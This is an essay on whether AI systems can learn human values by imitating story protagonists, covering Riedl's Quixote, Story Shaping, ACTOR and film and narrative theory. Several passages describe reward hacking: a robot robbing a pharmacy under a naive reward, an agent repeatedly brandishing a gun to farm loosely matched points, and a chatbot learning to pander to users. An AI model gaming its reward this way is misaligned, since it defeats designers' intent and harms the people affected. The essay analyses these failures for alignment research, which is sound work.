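# Narrative role and moral approval in machines that learn values from stories

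## The proposal to learn values from protagonists

Value alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and conduct accord with human values. One approach is to write the values down as rules, and another is to have the system learn them from something people have already produced. In 2016 Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed using stories, because they are full of people behaving well and badly and most have a main character whom a machine could imitate. He made the case in several papers and, most plainly, in a radio interview, Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016). Whether the proposal works depends at least as much on stories as on machines, because it assumes that being the main character is good evidence that one's conduct meets with approval.

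### Rules, rewards and the pharmacy

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the best-known attempt at rules for robots, are fictional. The first forbids a robot to harm a human being. In a workshop talk recorded in the National Academies' *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (2017), Riedl complained that the laws do not clearly define harm, leaving open whether it is physical, psychological or both. Defining harm would only be a start. In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), Riedl and Harrison argue that programmers cannot list human values exhaustively, so a machine should learn them.

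In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are hard to talk a model out of. But situations often arise that the rules weren't written for, and following them rigidly then leads to bad results. Askell and colleagues mostly favor cultivating values and judgment, while keeping a few absolute prohibitions.

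Riedl trains an agent (the program that learns) by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it as a loop in which the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Training pushes the agent toward the behavior that earns the largest total reward. It doesn't push the agent to respect anything the designer left out of the reward.

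In an example from Georgia Tech's 2016 press release *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, someone asks a robot to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. The robot could rob the pharmacy and run, or it could wait in line, deal politely with the pharmacist and pay. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the designer gives 20 points for bringing the drugs home and takes off one point per step. A robbery in 6 steps scores 14. Withdrawing cash, queueing and paying might take 15 steps, for a score of 5. The robot would therefore choose robbery, without any malice. Harrison and Riedl (2016) built a small simulated version of the errand in *Towards Learning From Stories*. They likewise explain that an agent rewarded only for getting the drugs will tend to steal them, because theft takes the fewest actions.

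The designer could subtract 50 points for stealing, but the robot might then push to the front of the queue. A penalty for that would leave some other rudeness unpenalized, and the list has no obvious end. When a few people are asked to tell a short story about going to the pharmacy, their characters stand in line and pay, though nobody told the storytellers to include that. As Riedl observed in the interview, people who tell even such simple stories tend to tell the computer what *should* happen. The idea has considerable appeal because rewarding the robot for doing what the character does also rewards it for queueing and paying, without the designer having to list either. Quixote, the program that Riedl and Harrison built on this idea, turns stories into such rewards.

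A story-based reward is a score that designers compute from stories and train an agent to maximise. Like nearly every reward, it is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters. Nobody can measure acceptable conduct directly, so the reward measures resemblance to a character in a story, which a program can score.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions produced by some ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes, for example, because typical human drivers have shorter commutes when average speed is higher. But the proxy and the true reward can diverge by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches, and an agent that maximises the proxy may end up in those situations. Laidlaw and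 colleagues call this reward hacking if the true reward then falls below what the base policy achieved. They found it in simulations of traffic control, pandemic mitigation and blood glucose regulation, and in the training of language models on human feedback.

Training can also go wrong when the reward is faultless. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that competently pursue an unintended goal because that goal led to good performance in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a standard case, in which a video-game agent earns its reward only by collecting a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level. When the experimenters move it, the agent ignores it and runs to the end anyway. This is misgeneralization, learning a rule that fits the training cases but departs from the intended rule in new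 ones. The same could happen with stories. If the protagonist of every training story is also the person who behaves decently, an agent could learn either "do what decent people do" or "do what the main character does", since both rules fit the stories.

### Machine enculturation

Riedl (2016), in the position paper *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, proposes an aim broader than pharmacy errands. He calls it machine enculturation, which means instilling social norms, customs, values and etiquette into computers so that they relate to people more readily and avoid harming them or disrupting social life. He writes that in a perfect world, humanity would come with a user manual that one could scan in. No such manual exists, but different cultures have their collected works of fiction, which range from fables, such as George Washington confessing to chopping down the cherry tree, to stories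 meant only to entertain. Riedl thinks even the latter can serve as "examples of protagonists existing within and enacting the values of the culture", whether the protagonist is eating at a restaurant or saving the world.

Stories have practical advantages as teaching material. They can make a character's thoughts explicit, which no recording of real behaviour does, and almost anyone can tell one, so people with no training in programming could instruct a machine. Riedl also acknowledges drawbacks. Storytellers leave out whatever they expect their audience to know. Worse, any story interesting enough to tell is in some sense an outlier. A news report of a bank robbery, for example, contains the details that set that robbery apart from others. Riedl responds that one can often infer what is normal from how a story departs from it, and that researchers can commission typical stories where they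 need them.

In the interview, Riedl distinguishes the existing system from his long-term vision. The existing system learned from routines that people wrote on request, in simple lines such as "John walks to the bank". The long-term vision is to feed a computer the whole output of a culture, including television, films and books, and have it "reverse engineer the values out". The argument about protagonists is an argument for the long-term vision, where nobody has asked the storytellers to model good behaviour.

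That argument links narrative role with moral approval, and the two are easy to confuse. A character's narrative role is its function in the plot. The protagonist is the character whose goals organise the plot, and the antagonist is the one who opposes those goals. Neither word implies a moral judgment. In *The Cambridge Introduction to Narrative*, Abbott defines the antagonist as the protagonist's opponent, though he adds that this is commonly the enemy of the hero. The lesson plan that Science Friday published with the interview defines the protagonist as the main character, who must overcome obstacles, and doesn't require the character to be good. LitCharts, a study-guide site, says that many protagonists are dishonest or even criminal.

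Moral approval is someone's judgment that conduct is right or acceptable. An author may approve of what an audience condemns, and a character or narrator may approve of something that the work as a whole does not endorse. A culture's values may also have changed since a story was written, as Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil*, a magazine article on Riedl's research, remarks of some of the values in the Bible. Moral approval is also different from being pleased. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, notes that a chatbot rewarded in training for saying what users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions.

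### The argument in the interview

Riedl did not set his argument out in steps. It emerges from his answers to an interviewer who kept raising awkward cases, among them television violence and the fraudster Bernie Madoff. Put together, the answers come to this:

1. Storytellers put the values they cherish into their protagonists.
2. Antagonists show the opposite values and get punished for it.
3. Antiheroes (protagonists who repeatedly violate moral principles the audience holds, yet keep some of its sympathy) are a small minority.
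4. A machine that learns from a whole culture's stories picks up the most frequent pattern in them.
5. So a machine that learns to act like protagonists will approximate conduct of which the culture approves.

Riedl's first premise is that authors "cannot help but to instill" their values in their stories, though he hedges with "in most parts". The second is that antagonists get their "just desserts". If so, a learner can use outcomes as well as roles, and can learn that certain behaviour ends badly. The third, his reply to the television objection, is that shows with antiheroes exist but are "a vast minority" of what society has produced.

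The argument depends most on the fourth premise, because it is supposed to make the exceptions harmless. Riedl argues that whatever recurs most in the stories will dominate what the system learns, and that this tends to be what the society cherishes. For the same reason, he refuses to pick the stories. He told Vice that a curator claims to know better than all of society what is right, whereas more examples make it easier to find the "average behavior". But Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist quoted in the same article, sees no way to avoid filtering and calls the choice of stories a political question.

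The fourth premise is ambiguous because it doesn't say among which characters "most frequent" is measured. If the learner averages over every character in every story, villains and bystanders count as much as heroes, and the argument has nothing to do with protagonists. If it averages over protagonists alone, someone or something must first identify them. The second version is therefore the one worth examining. The Georgia Tech release also suggests it, since it describes Quixote as learning that reward comes from acting like the protagonist, and not from acting randomly or like the antagonist.

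### Three readings of the conclusion

The conclusion is still loose. It could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may be no evidence at all for another.

On the weakest reading, the culture (or the audience, or the author) judges most of what protagonists do to be acceptable.

The comparative reading is that audiences approve of protagonists' conduct more than other characters' conduct. This neither implies nor follows from the claim that audiences usually approve of what protagonists do. Suppose that, in some body of fiction, audiences approve of 80 percent of what protagonists do and 90 percent of what their loyal friends do. Protagonists usually meet with approval, but a machine would do better to copy the friends. In some gangster novels, the figures might be 40 percent for the protagonist and 20 percent for everyone else. The protagonist is then the best model available, but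 still a bad one because audiences don't approve of most of what the protagonist does.

The strongest reading of the proposal is that copying protagonists is safe. This is a claim about the machine's conduct after training, and no statistic about stories can establish it alone. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy, resemblance to a protagonist might correlate well with approval across everything that characters ordinarily do, yet the correlation might break once an agent maximises resemblance. Approval also depends on circumstances. A detective may be right to kick in a door, given what the film has shown about the room behind it, but a household robot that has learned to kick in doors may not have that justification. A high average also does not measure how serious the failures are, since a machine that behaves acceptably 95 times in 100 may do something trivial or something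 terrible in the other five.

Riedl did not promise strict safety. At the National Academies workshop he distinguished a strong form of value alignment, in which a robot never harms people even unintentionally, from a weak form, in which it shares human values and conforms to them. He thought the strong form was nearly impossible. In a passage of their paper that Vice quotes, he and Harrison acknowledge the possibility that "extreme circumstances will result in psychotic-appearing behavior" even in an agent trained on stories. How close a machine needs to come to the strong form depends on what people intend to let it do.

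### What would count as evidence

Testing the first premise requires a way to tell what a work endorses without already assuming that the protagonist speaks for it. Asking authors would be of limited help, because the premise is about values they express without trying. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), a study of the morals that language models draw from stories, cites a long line of narrative theory holding that readers infer lessons from events instead of receiving explicit rules. It also cites psychological research showing that these lessons depend on the cultural narratives readers already know. A reader from another culture could therefore take a different value from a protagonist than the one the author put there.

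The second premise contains two claims that need separate tests. The first is that antagonists behave worse than protagonists, and testing it requires judging the conduct of both. The second is that antagonists' punishment corresponds to their wrongdoing. Counting defeated antagonists would not show this, because an antagonist opposes the protagonist's goals and so tends to lose when the protagonist succeeds, whoever was in the right. Robin Hood, an example Vice raises, is a criminal whose opponents have the law on their side.

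Any count used to test the third premise depends on the unit and on whose principles determine who is an antihero. A single television series with an antihero may contain far more text than a hundred fables, and a learner trained on text is exposed to them in that proportion. Counting antiheroes also leaves out the ordinary hero who does one indefensible thing, which a machine could copy just as well.

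Evidence on the fourth premise has to come from learning systems. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) applies a version of it to today's language models, which play virtuous characters more faithfully than villains. The usual explanation is safety training, which the paper traces to human text in which prosocial narratives predominate. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on 6,000 stories about people, some helpful and some dismissive, and found that the model's assistant persona took on behaviour selectively, from the characters it resembled. If resemblance matters as well as frequency, counting well-behaved protagonists will not by itself predict what a model learns.

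On the weakest and the comparative readings of the conclusion, judgments of characters' conduct, sorted by narrative role, would do much to settle whether the final step holds. Testing the claim that copying is safe requires the equivalent of moving the coin, which means placing a trained agent in situations where acting like the protagonist differs from acting acceptably. Pharmacy stories cannot provide this test because their main character is also the well-behaved customer.

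## How Quixote turns stories into rewards

Besides the pharmacy errand, Harrison and Riedl tested Quixote on a simulated bank robbery called Robbery World. Its main character is the robber, so acting like the protagonist is different from acting acceptably. *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) describes the algorithm in enough detail to work out what it rewards, and the reward does not depend on who the protagonist is.

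The paper is about video game characters, not ethics. Games need enemies, companions and background characters, and making them takes programming skill. Harrison and Riedl want people who can't program to be able to train such characters by telling stories. Their standard is believability, which means roughly that the characters do what people would expect in the situation, so a bank robber who robs the bank meets it.

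### From sixty stories to a set of plots

Quixote starts from many short accounts of the same kind of event. For Robbery World, Harrison and Riedl reused 60 stories that Riedl and others had collected for a 2013 project on story generation. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, described how they thought a bank robbery would take place. They had to write simple sentences with one verb each and no pronouns, and use two given characters, John the robber and Sally the teller. In the paper's example, John shows Sally a gun and demands money, and she hands it over. After he leaves, she calls the police, who arrest him, and the story ends with his conviction.

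People word the same event differently, skip steps and make mistakes, so Quixote groups sentences with similar meanings. For instance, "John showed Sally his gun" and "John pointed a gun at Sally" should go in the same group. Each group counts as one plot event, and Quixote discards any sentence that fits no group. It then learns from the stories which orders of events are possible and generates a cleaned set of plots. The 60 robbery stories yielded about 350,000 plots, most of which differ only slightly in the order of events.

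This cleaning already applies a version of Riedl's argument that the most frequent pattern should dominate. Suppose one storyteller in 60 had John lose his nerve and apologize to Sally. That sentence would probably resemble no other, so Quixote would throw it out as noise. Quixote keeps what many storytellers mentioned, whether or not any of them approved of it.

### Matching events to actions

The storytellers knew nothing about the simulation, so Quixote has to work out which plot events correspond to things the characters can actually do. Each available action has a short label in English. Quixote turns every word into a vector (a list of numbers) with word2vec, a program that assigns similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Adding up the vectors of the words gives one vector for the whole sentence or label. The similarity between a plot event E, which contains n sentences,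 and an action label A is then

sim(E, A) = (1/n) × Σ cos(e, A)

where the sum runs over the sentences e in the event. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula is therefore just an average of how closely the label resembles each sentence. If an event has three sentences with cosines of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60, its similarity to the action is 0.75.

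Whether that is close enough depends on a threshold. The event and the action match at 0.7 but not at 0.8. Quixote then deletes every plot event that matches no action. In the printed example, Robbery World has no action for convicting anybody, so correct matching removes John's conviction from the story.

### The tree and the reward

Quixote arranges the remaining plots in a trajectory tree. Every path from the root to the tip of a branch is one complete plot, and plots that begin alike share a path until they diverge. As the agent acts, Quixote keeps track of the agent's place in the tree. The agent earns points for entering the bank only when that is a possible next event, so it can't keep collecting them by walking in and out.

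An action that advances the plot earns 2 points multiplied by its similarity to the story event. Every other action receives a 1-point penalty. Harrison and Riedl chose these values because they gave acceptable results in practice.

Suppose the tree contains a single plot with four events, and that the similarities (invented here) are as follows.

| Action | Similarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| John enters the bank | 0.90 | 1.8 |
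| John shows Sally the gun | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| Sally gives John the money | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| John leaves the bank | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The sequence earns 6.6 points. If John instead enters, opens the cash register himself, takes the money and leaves, only his entrance advances the plot. Leaving doesn't count because the next step in the tree is for him to show the gun. The total is 1.8 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.2, so the armed threat earns 7.8 points more than the quiet theft.

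The agent discovers such differences through Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it corrects the estimate. With Harrison and Riedl's settings, the correction is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.5 × [r + 0.9 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, and the maximum is the best estimate for any action a′ in the new state s′. The factor 0.5 sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The factor 0.9 makes a reward worth 10 percent less for every step of delay. With that discount, the armed robbery is worth about 5.7 points and the quiet theft about −0.6. The agent trained for 500,000 episodes, often acting at random in the early ones and increasingly relying on its estimates later.

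Learning by trial and error also lets the agent fill in steps that the next event requires but the storytellers left out, even though each one loses it a point. The agent doesn't have to reproduce any particular story. Harrison and Riedl treat the plots as defining a space of believable behavior, and the agent looks for the most rewarding route through it.

### Robbery World

The simulation contains John, Sally and the police, who can be inside or outside the bank. The characters can move, pass objects to each other, draw and fire guns, open the cash register and stash the money. Sally can also press the alarm or call the police, and the police can arrest people. There are 97 actions in all, and only one can happen at a time. A run ends when John leaves with the money, is arrested or is killed. A single learned policy selects the next action for the whole cast, including whether John draws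 his gun and whether Sally presses the alarm.

Harrison and Riedl call a policy consistent if its best sequence of actions corresponds to one of the plots used in training. They first trained agents on two simpler rewards that didn't use stories. With a reward for reaching any ending, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he took the money. With a reward for John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the register, took the cash and walked out. Both policies counted as inconsistent. The first skipped the events that should have led up to the arrest, and the second left out any dealings with Sally or the police, which every story in the corpus included.

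This is a reasonable test of believability, since a robbery stopped before it starts makes a poor game scene, but it would be a perverse test of ethics. The run with the early arrest fails even though the bank keeps its money and nobody threatens Sally, although one might object to arresting a man who hasn't yet done anything. The run with the quiet theft also fails, though John physically harms nobody. A run that followed the printed example, including the use of a gun, would pass.

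Harrison and Riedl first matched story events to actions by hand, and the resulting policy was consistent. They then used the similarity formula to do the matching at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the tree | Learned behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | Consistent, but the police never appear |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Consistent, and close to the result with hand matching |
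| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | Technically consistent, but John keeps showing Sally the gun |

At 0.8, a stricter setting for comparing words, the formula did not match the police's actions to the events involving them. The police therefore dropped out of the plots and nobody arrests John, the robber, although no one had decided that he should go unpunished.

At 0.7, the formula missed two events, Sally taking the money from the register and the police arriving. The agent learned to perform both anyway, presumably because later events required them.

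The strangest result came at a threshold of 0.6. No action in the simulation reasonably corresponds to John *seeing* Sally, but Quixote used similarity of wording as a proxy for similarity of events, and it accepted a match that cleared the threshold. With bad matches like this, showing Sally the gun counted as many different plot events. The agent has an incentive to take actions with such matches, because any match that clears 0.6 earns at least 1.2 points while an unmatched action loses 1. The tree stops an agent from being rewarded twice for the same event, but not from being rewarded for several events in a row with the same action. Harrison and Riedl acknowledge that most people would probably find the behavior unnatural, even though it satisfies their definition of consistency.

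### What earns the points

Quixote rewards actions that advance a plot the stories support, regardless of who performs them. The algorithm keeps no record of which character is the protagonist. John is the protagonist, and Sally and the police are antagonists insofar as they oppose him, but Sally's alarm call earns points on the same terms as John's threat.

Quixote keeps no record of moral approval either. The storytellers described how they thought a robbery would go, but nobody asked them whether John was right to commit one. Riedl's argument relies on stories ending with bad characters getting what they deserve, but Quixote treats an arrest as one more event that advances the plot, worth up to 2 points like any other. An agent trained this way therefore has no reason to treat the arrest as a penalty for the robbery, and if anything the arrest adds to the reward for a plot that contains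 both.

This doesn't fit well with Georgia Tech's description of a reward for acting like the protagonist. That description is more accurate for the pharmacy errand, where there is only one agent and the stories follow the customer. But even there, the researchers decided what to approve. Harrison and Riedl explain in their paper on the errand that they drew up the chart of permitted events by hand and left out theft. The chart generated 213 acceptable stories. Each new event on it earned a base reward of 10, weighted by the share of stories in which the event occurs. The agent bought the drugs, and when both attempts to get a prescription failed, it bought a weaker medicine that didn't need one.

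That result is a success for the method because it shows that a designer can turn stories about proper conduct into a reward that makes an agent behave properly. But Robbery World applies the same basic idea to stories about a crime, and the agent learns to commit it.

In February 2016, Riedl spoke to the Guardian about scrambled stories and "Robin Hood crimes", and Quixote's design suggests how it would handle both. If a few stories had their events out of order, the cleaning step should filter out the errors, because it learns the order from the whole corpus. If most of the stories were scrambled in the same way, Quixote would learn that order as normal.

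A crime committed for a good cause is harder to handle. If the hero in 60 stories robs a rich man and gives the money to the poor, the robbery and the gift become separate plot events, and the agent is rewarded for the robbery as soon as it happens, whether or not the gift follows. The problem is worse if the agent's simulation has no action for giving money away. Quixote would then delete the gift from every plot, just as correct matching deletes John's conviction, even though the gift is why the storytellers approve of the hero, and it would still reward the agent for the robbery.

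### Story Shaping

Seven years later, a group including Riedl used a single story instead of dozens to guide an agent. In *Story Shaping*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023) train the agent to play text games, in which the player reads descriptions of places and types short commands.

Their system converts the story into a knowledge graph, a set of facts that each consist of a subject, a relation and an object. The sentence "I drink coffee in the kitchen" yields the facts (You, DRINK, coffee) and (You, in, kitchen). As the agent plays, it builds a second graph of what is true in the game, partly by having a language model answer questions such as "Where am I?" Whenever a new fact in the game's graph also appears in the story's graph, the agent earns a bonus. In slightly simplified notation, its reward at each step is

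r′ = r + α × (n × ρ) + β × x

where r is the game's own score, n is the number of newly matched facts and ρ is a fixed bonus for each. The term x rewards the agent for discovering new facts about the game world, and α and β set the weight of the two bonuses.

For example, in a game about getting to work, winning is worth 5 points. The guiding story has the narrator eat a Pop-Tart and take a shower first. Leaving aside the bonus for exploring, if each matched fact added 1 point (an invented figure), an agent that went straight to work would earn 5 points, and one that also ate and showered would earn 7. The graph doesn't store the order of events, so the agent must find a workable order by trial and error. The formula also doesn't deduct points for actions the story doesn't mention, whereas Quixote takes off a point.

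Story Shaping comes closer than Quixote to rewarding an agent for acting like the main character. The designer gives the agent the narrator's role by writing the story in the first person. The story's "I" becomes "You" in the graph, which refers to the agent, so the agent earns bonuses for doing what the narrator did. These bonuses still don't depend on whether anyone approves of the narrator.

Peng and colleagues first tested the method on three everyday games, in which the player gets ready for work, buys clothes or sees a doctor. They compared each agent with one trained without a story, over 20 runs. Both kinds of agent won equally often, but the agents with stories took more steps and scored much higher for common sense. In the game about getting to work, they averaged 16.3 steps instead of 7.25 and scored 3.9 out of 4 for common sense instead of 0.4. That score is weak evidence of common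 sense, because the points in this game are for eating the Pop-Tart and using the shower, the two things the agent was told to do in the story.

Human readers are a better test. Peng and colleagues recruited 30 people to compare transcripts of the games, with at least 10 judging each pair. In the game about getting to work, 64 percent said the agent with a story showed more common sense and knowledge of social norms, and 9 percent chose the other agent. The figures were 67 and 8 percent for the game about buying clothes, and 54 and 23 percent for the game about seeing a doctor, where the difference was not statistically significant.

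The experiment most relevant to moral approval used a fantasy game and four stories, about a brave adventurer, a cowardly thief, a lazy bum and a thug. In the thug's story, the narrator wants revenge on a watchmaker who cheated him. He finds the watchmaker in the Sermon Hall, kills him with a blow and leaves through a meadow. Another 29 people read pairs of transcripts and had to say which agent in each pair was playing a named character. One agent had been trained on that character's story and the other on a different character's.

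| Character | Readers who chose correctly |
|---|---|
| Thief | 58% |
| Adventurer | 63% |
| Bum | 65% |
| Thug | 73% |

Every agent also completed the game in all its test runs. With so few readers, the thug's lead over the others may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the method works less well for a killer than for an adventurer. This is useful to game designers, who need violent characters as well as heroes. It also confirms that a story-based reward can faithfully reproduce a main character's conduct whether or not that conduct is acceptable.

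Peng and colleagues also had ChatGPT write the guiding stories, and the agents still learned from them even when the stories mentioned objects that the game lacked. They did not get a thug's story this way because, they explain, ChatGPT was not allowed to talk about violence. The only moral filter in the experiment was thus a restriction that OpenAI had placed on its chatbot. When a person wrote the thug's story, the agent was rewarded for the murder.

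### Later systems

Follow-up work has made characters easier to change. *Dialogue Shaping* (2023) keeps Story Shaping's reward but replaces the story with hints that one ChatGPT agent gathers by questioning another, which plays a character in the game. *Thespian* (2023) addresses the need to retrain or reprogram earlier agents before they could play more than one character. *TALES* (2025), a collection of text games for testing agents, mentions later work in which the same agent quickly learns a new persona. Harrison and Riedl have meanwhile pursued approval more directly, working with Al Nahian, Tasrin and others on *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025), which labels conduct in a children's comic as acceptable or unacceptable.

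The closest recent relative of these systems is *ACTOR* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group. The researchers extracted what characters said and did in 143 whole works of literature, along with the characters' thoughts beforehand and what happened next. For each action, a language model generated three alternatives that would be plausible in the scene but out of character. Gao and colleagues then trained models to prefer the real action to one of the alternatives, and also to raise the probability of the real action itself. They withheld titles and characters' names so that the models could not rely on remembering the books.

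In the test, a model had to pick what a character actually did from four options, given the character's profile and history. The best model answered 86 percent of 17,560 questions correctly, up from 77 percent before training, and did about as well on 28 works it had not trained on. It imitates characters much better than anything Quixote could produce. But the correct answer is always what the character did, and two of the cases that Gao and colleagues describe show how little a correct answer has to do with moral approval.

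One case concerns a cold, miserly man who has reformed, recognisably Dickens's Scrooge, and whose clerk arrives late. Before training, the model had him punish the clerk and refuse to support the clerk's family. After training, it correctly had him raise the clerk's salary. In the other case, a character has drawn his sword to kill an opponent when someone else steps in. Before training, the model had him give up the attack and shield his intended victim, which counted as a mistake. After training, it had him turn his sword on the person who intervened, which was the right answer.

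## Being the protagonist, holding the viewpoint and winning sympathy

Quixote and Story Shaping did not have to work out who a story's protagonist was, but a machine that learned from a whole culture's novels and films, as Riedl envisages, would. The obvious definition of a protagonist is "the character we identify with", which can mean the character whose goals drive the plot, the one whose experiences we follow most closely, or the one whose side we take. Taking a character's side has the most to do with moral approval and is the hardest of the three to detect in a text.

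### Smith's three levels

In *Altered States* (1994), the film scholar Murray Smith breaks identification down into three levels of engagement: recognition, alignment and allegiance. He calls the three together the structure of sympathy. His book *Engaging Characters* (1995) has a chapter on each level.

Recognition means putting a character together from scattered images or sentences and treating the result as one continuing person. Viewers usually do this without noticing. Smith points to films that interfere with it, such as Luis Buñuel's *That Obscure Object of Desire*, in which two actresses play the same woman. Novelists can interfere with it by changing a character's name. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, the former convict Jean Valjean becomes mayor of a town under the name Madeleine. A program that missed the connection would treat him as two characters, a thief and a philanthropist.

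Viewpoint alignment is how closely a narrative follows a character and how much it reveals of that character's mind. (Smith calls this "alignment", but he doesn't mean value alignment.) Its first component, spatial attachment, is how far the narrative stays with one character instead of moving among several. Its second, subjective access, is how much the audience learns of what a character thinks and feels. The two can vary separately. In *The Maltese Falcon*, Dashiell Hammett follows the detective Sam Spade from scene to scene without reporting his thoughts, so attachment is about as high as it can be and access is very low.

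Smith disputes the common assumption among critics that a shot from a character's optical position brings the audience especially close to that character. Smith notes that horror films often use such shots to hide who is looking. Hardly any viewers side with the shark in the opening of *Jaws*, even though it shows a swimmer's legs from the shark's position.

Allegiance is siding with a character because one evaluates the character favorably. On Smith's account, viewers must believe they have reliable access to the character's state of mind, understand the circumstances, and judge the character morally on that basis. The character's actions affect this judgment, but so do music and visual imagery. Smith also mentions attitudes to class, nation, age, ethnicity and gender, so allegiance may reflect loyalties that have little to do with the character's conduct.

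Even allegiance is not quite moral approval, because a viewer can prefer one character to the others without approving of any of them. Smith describes viewers as ranking characters in a system of preference. Eder (2025), in *Characters in Film and Other Media*, observes that in film noir, where all the characters are often flawed to some degree, viewers tend to orient themselves toward whoever behaves least immorally. For example, they might side with a blackmailer if all the other characters are murderers.

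A protagonist can also hold the viewpoint without winning sympathy at all. In the horror film *Maniac*, viewers follow the protagonist and know what he is thinking, but he rapes, murders and scalps people. Smith argues that most viewers therefore can't side with him, however much they know about him.

### Focalization

Smith compares viewpoint alignment to focalization, a term the literary theorist Gérard Genette introduced in 1972. Niederhoff's handbook entry *Focalization* defines it as selecting or restricting narrative information in relation to what the narrator, the characters or others in the world of the story know and experience. Genette distinguished three types by comparing what the narrator says with what a character knows.

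| Type | Genette's formula | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Narrator > Character | More than any of the characters knows |
| Internal | Narrator = Character | Only what a given character knows |
| External | Narrator < Character | Less than the character knows |

Genette also distinguished who sees from who speaks. At the start of *Great Expectations*, the adult Pip describes how, as a small boy, he drew conclusions about his dead relatives from the shapes of their tombstones. The thoughts are the boy's, but the elaborate and ironic language is the adult's. Niederhoff thinks it makes little sense to ask whether we see the scene through the boy, because the passage wavers between the boy and the adult.

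A passage can include only what a character knows and still not convey her viewpoint. A novel might begin by stating who a woman is, whom she married and how long she has lived in her town. She knows all of this, but the passage doesn't present events as she experiences them.

The terminology can mislead anyone who wants to label texts for a machine. The theorist Mieke Bal revised Genette's scheme and merged his zero and external types under the name external focalization, so her label covers both a narrator who knows everyone's thoughts and one who reports nobody's. Smith's two components avoid some of this confusion, because an annotator can record separately whom the narrative follows and whose thoughts it reveals.

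### A Hitchcock film in two parts

Smith applies his distinctions to Alfred Hitchcock's *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1956). Ben and Jo McKenna, an American couple on holiday in Morocco with their son Hank, befriend a Frenchman, Louis Bernard, and an English couple, the Draytons. Bernard is stabbed in a market and, as he dies, tells Ben about an assassination plot. The Draytons kidnap Hank to keep Ben quiet, and the McKennas pursue them to London.

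In the first part of the film, the audience's viewpoint alignment and allegiance are both with the McKennas. Hitchcock rarely leaves the couple, whose words and expressions show what they feel, while the people around them are hard to read. He leaves them for the chase that ends in Bernard's death, but then aligns the audience with Ben more closely than before. The shots get closer, the background noise fades, and only Ben and the viewer learn what Bernard whispers. Once Ben realises that the Draytons have taken Hank, the film has a sympathetic couple and a pair of villains. Smith considers these the best conditions for intense sympathy, because no other character's experiences compete for the audience's attention.

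In the second part, Hitchcock separates Ben from Jo and also follows the kidnappers. Viewers learn that Mrs. Drayton is kind to Hank and wants to protect him from her husband, who plans to strangle the boy. Ben, meanwhile, has become less appealing, because his habit of controlling his wife looks more sinister after the kidnapping, particularly when he coaxes her into taking tranquilizers. The McKennas now share the viewpoint with the kidnappers, but viewers still want the couple to get their son back, and Smith considers them the film's moral centre (the characters who set its moral standard) throughout.

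Mrs. Drayton's case also shows that viewpoint alignment and allegiance affect each other. She is a half-hearted, guilt-ridden kidnapper, but the audience can't know that while Hitchcock stays with the McKennas. Smith argues that staying with them invites viewers to divide the characters into good and evil. Once viewers learn more about her, her conduct is still wrong, but she no longer seems a plain villain. Similarly, when Ben looks for Hank at a taxidermist's, the audience shares his mistaken belief that the people there are a gang of criminals, because it knows no more than he does.

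Audiences usually know more about a protagonist's reasons than about anyone else's, and reasons often excuse what a person does. Suppose one film shows a father breaking into a pharmacy because his daughter will die without insulin, and another shows the same break-in from across the street and reveals nothing about the man. Viewers would probably judge the first man more kindly. So even if audiences approve of protagonists' conduct more than other people's, some of the difference may come from knowing their reasons and not from better conduct.

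### Plot role

None of Smith's levels is the same as being the protagonist. Eder treats plot role separately, classing characters as major or minor in what he calls a hierarchy of attention, as protagonists or antagonists in a conflict, and as heroes or villains in a structure of values. Protagonists and antagonists both tend to rank high in attention because they drive the plot.

In *Les Misérables*, the protagonist and the antagonist both have moral principles. Valjean has served nineteen years for stealing bread and repeatedly trying to escape. He then breaks the law again, lives under false names and brings up an orphan, Cosette. Javert, a police inspector, is the antagonist because he wants to return Valjean to prison and Valjean wants to stay free. But Javert is scrupulously honest and as hard on himself as on anyone else. When he comes to believe he was wrong to denounce the mayor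 as Valjean, he asks the mayor to dismiss him. Valjean is committed above all to mercy and Javert to the law, and readers can respect both commitments while thinking that Javert's makes him cruel.

Thénardier, an innkeeper who robs the dead at Waterloo and mistreats Cosette, opposes Valjean too. A machine trained to avoid acting like antagonists would learn to avoid Thénardier's thefts, but it might also learn to avoid Javert's honesty. And if someone retold the novel with Javert as the protagonist, Valjean would become the antagonist without doing anything differently.

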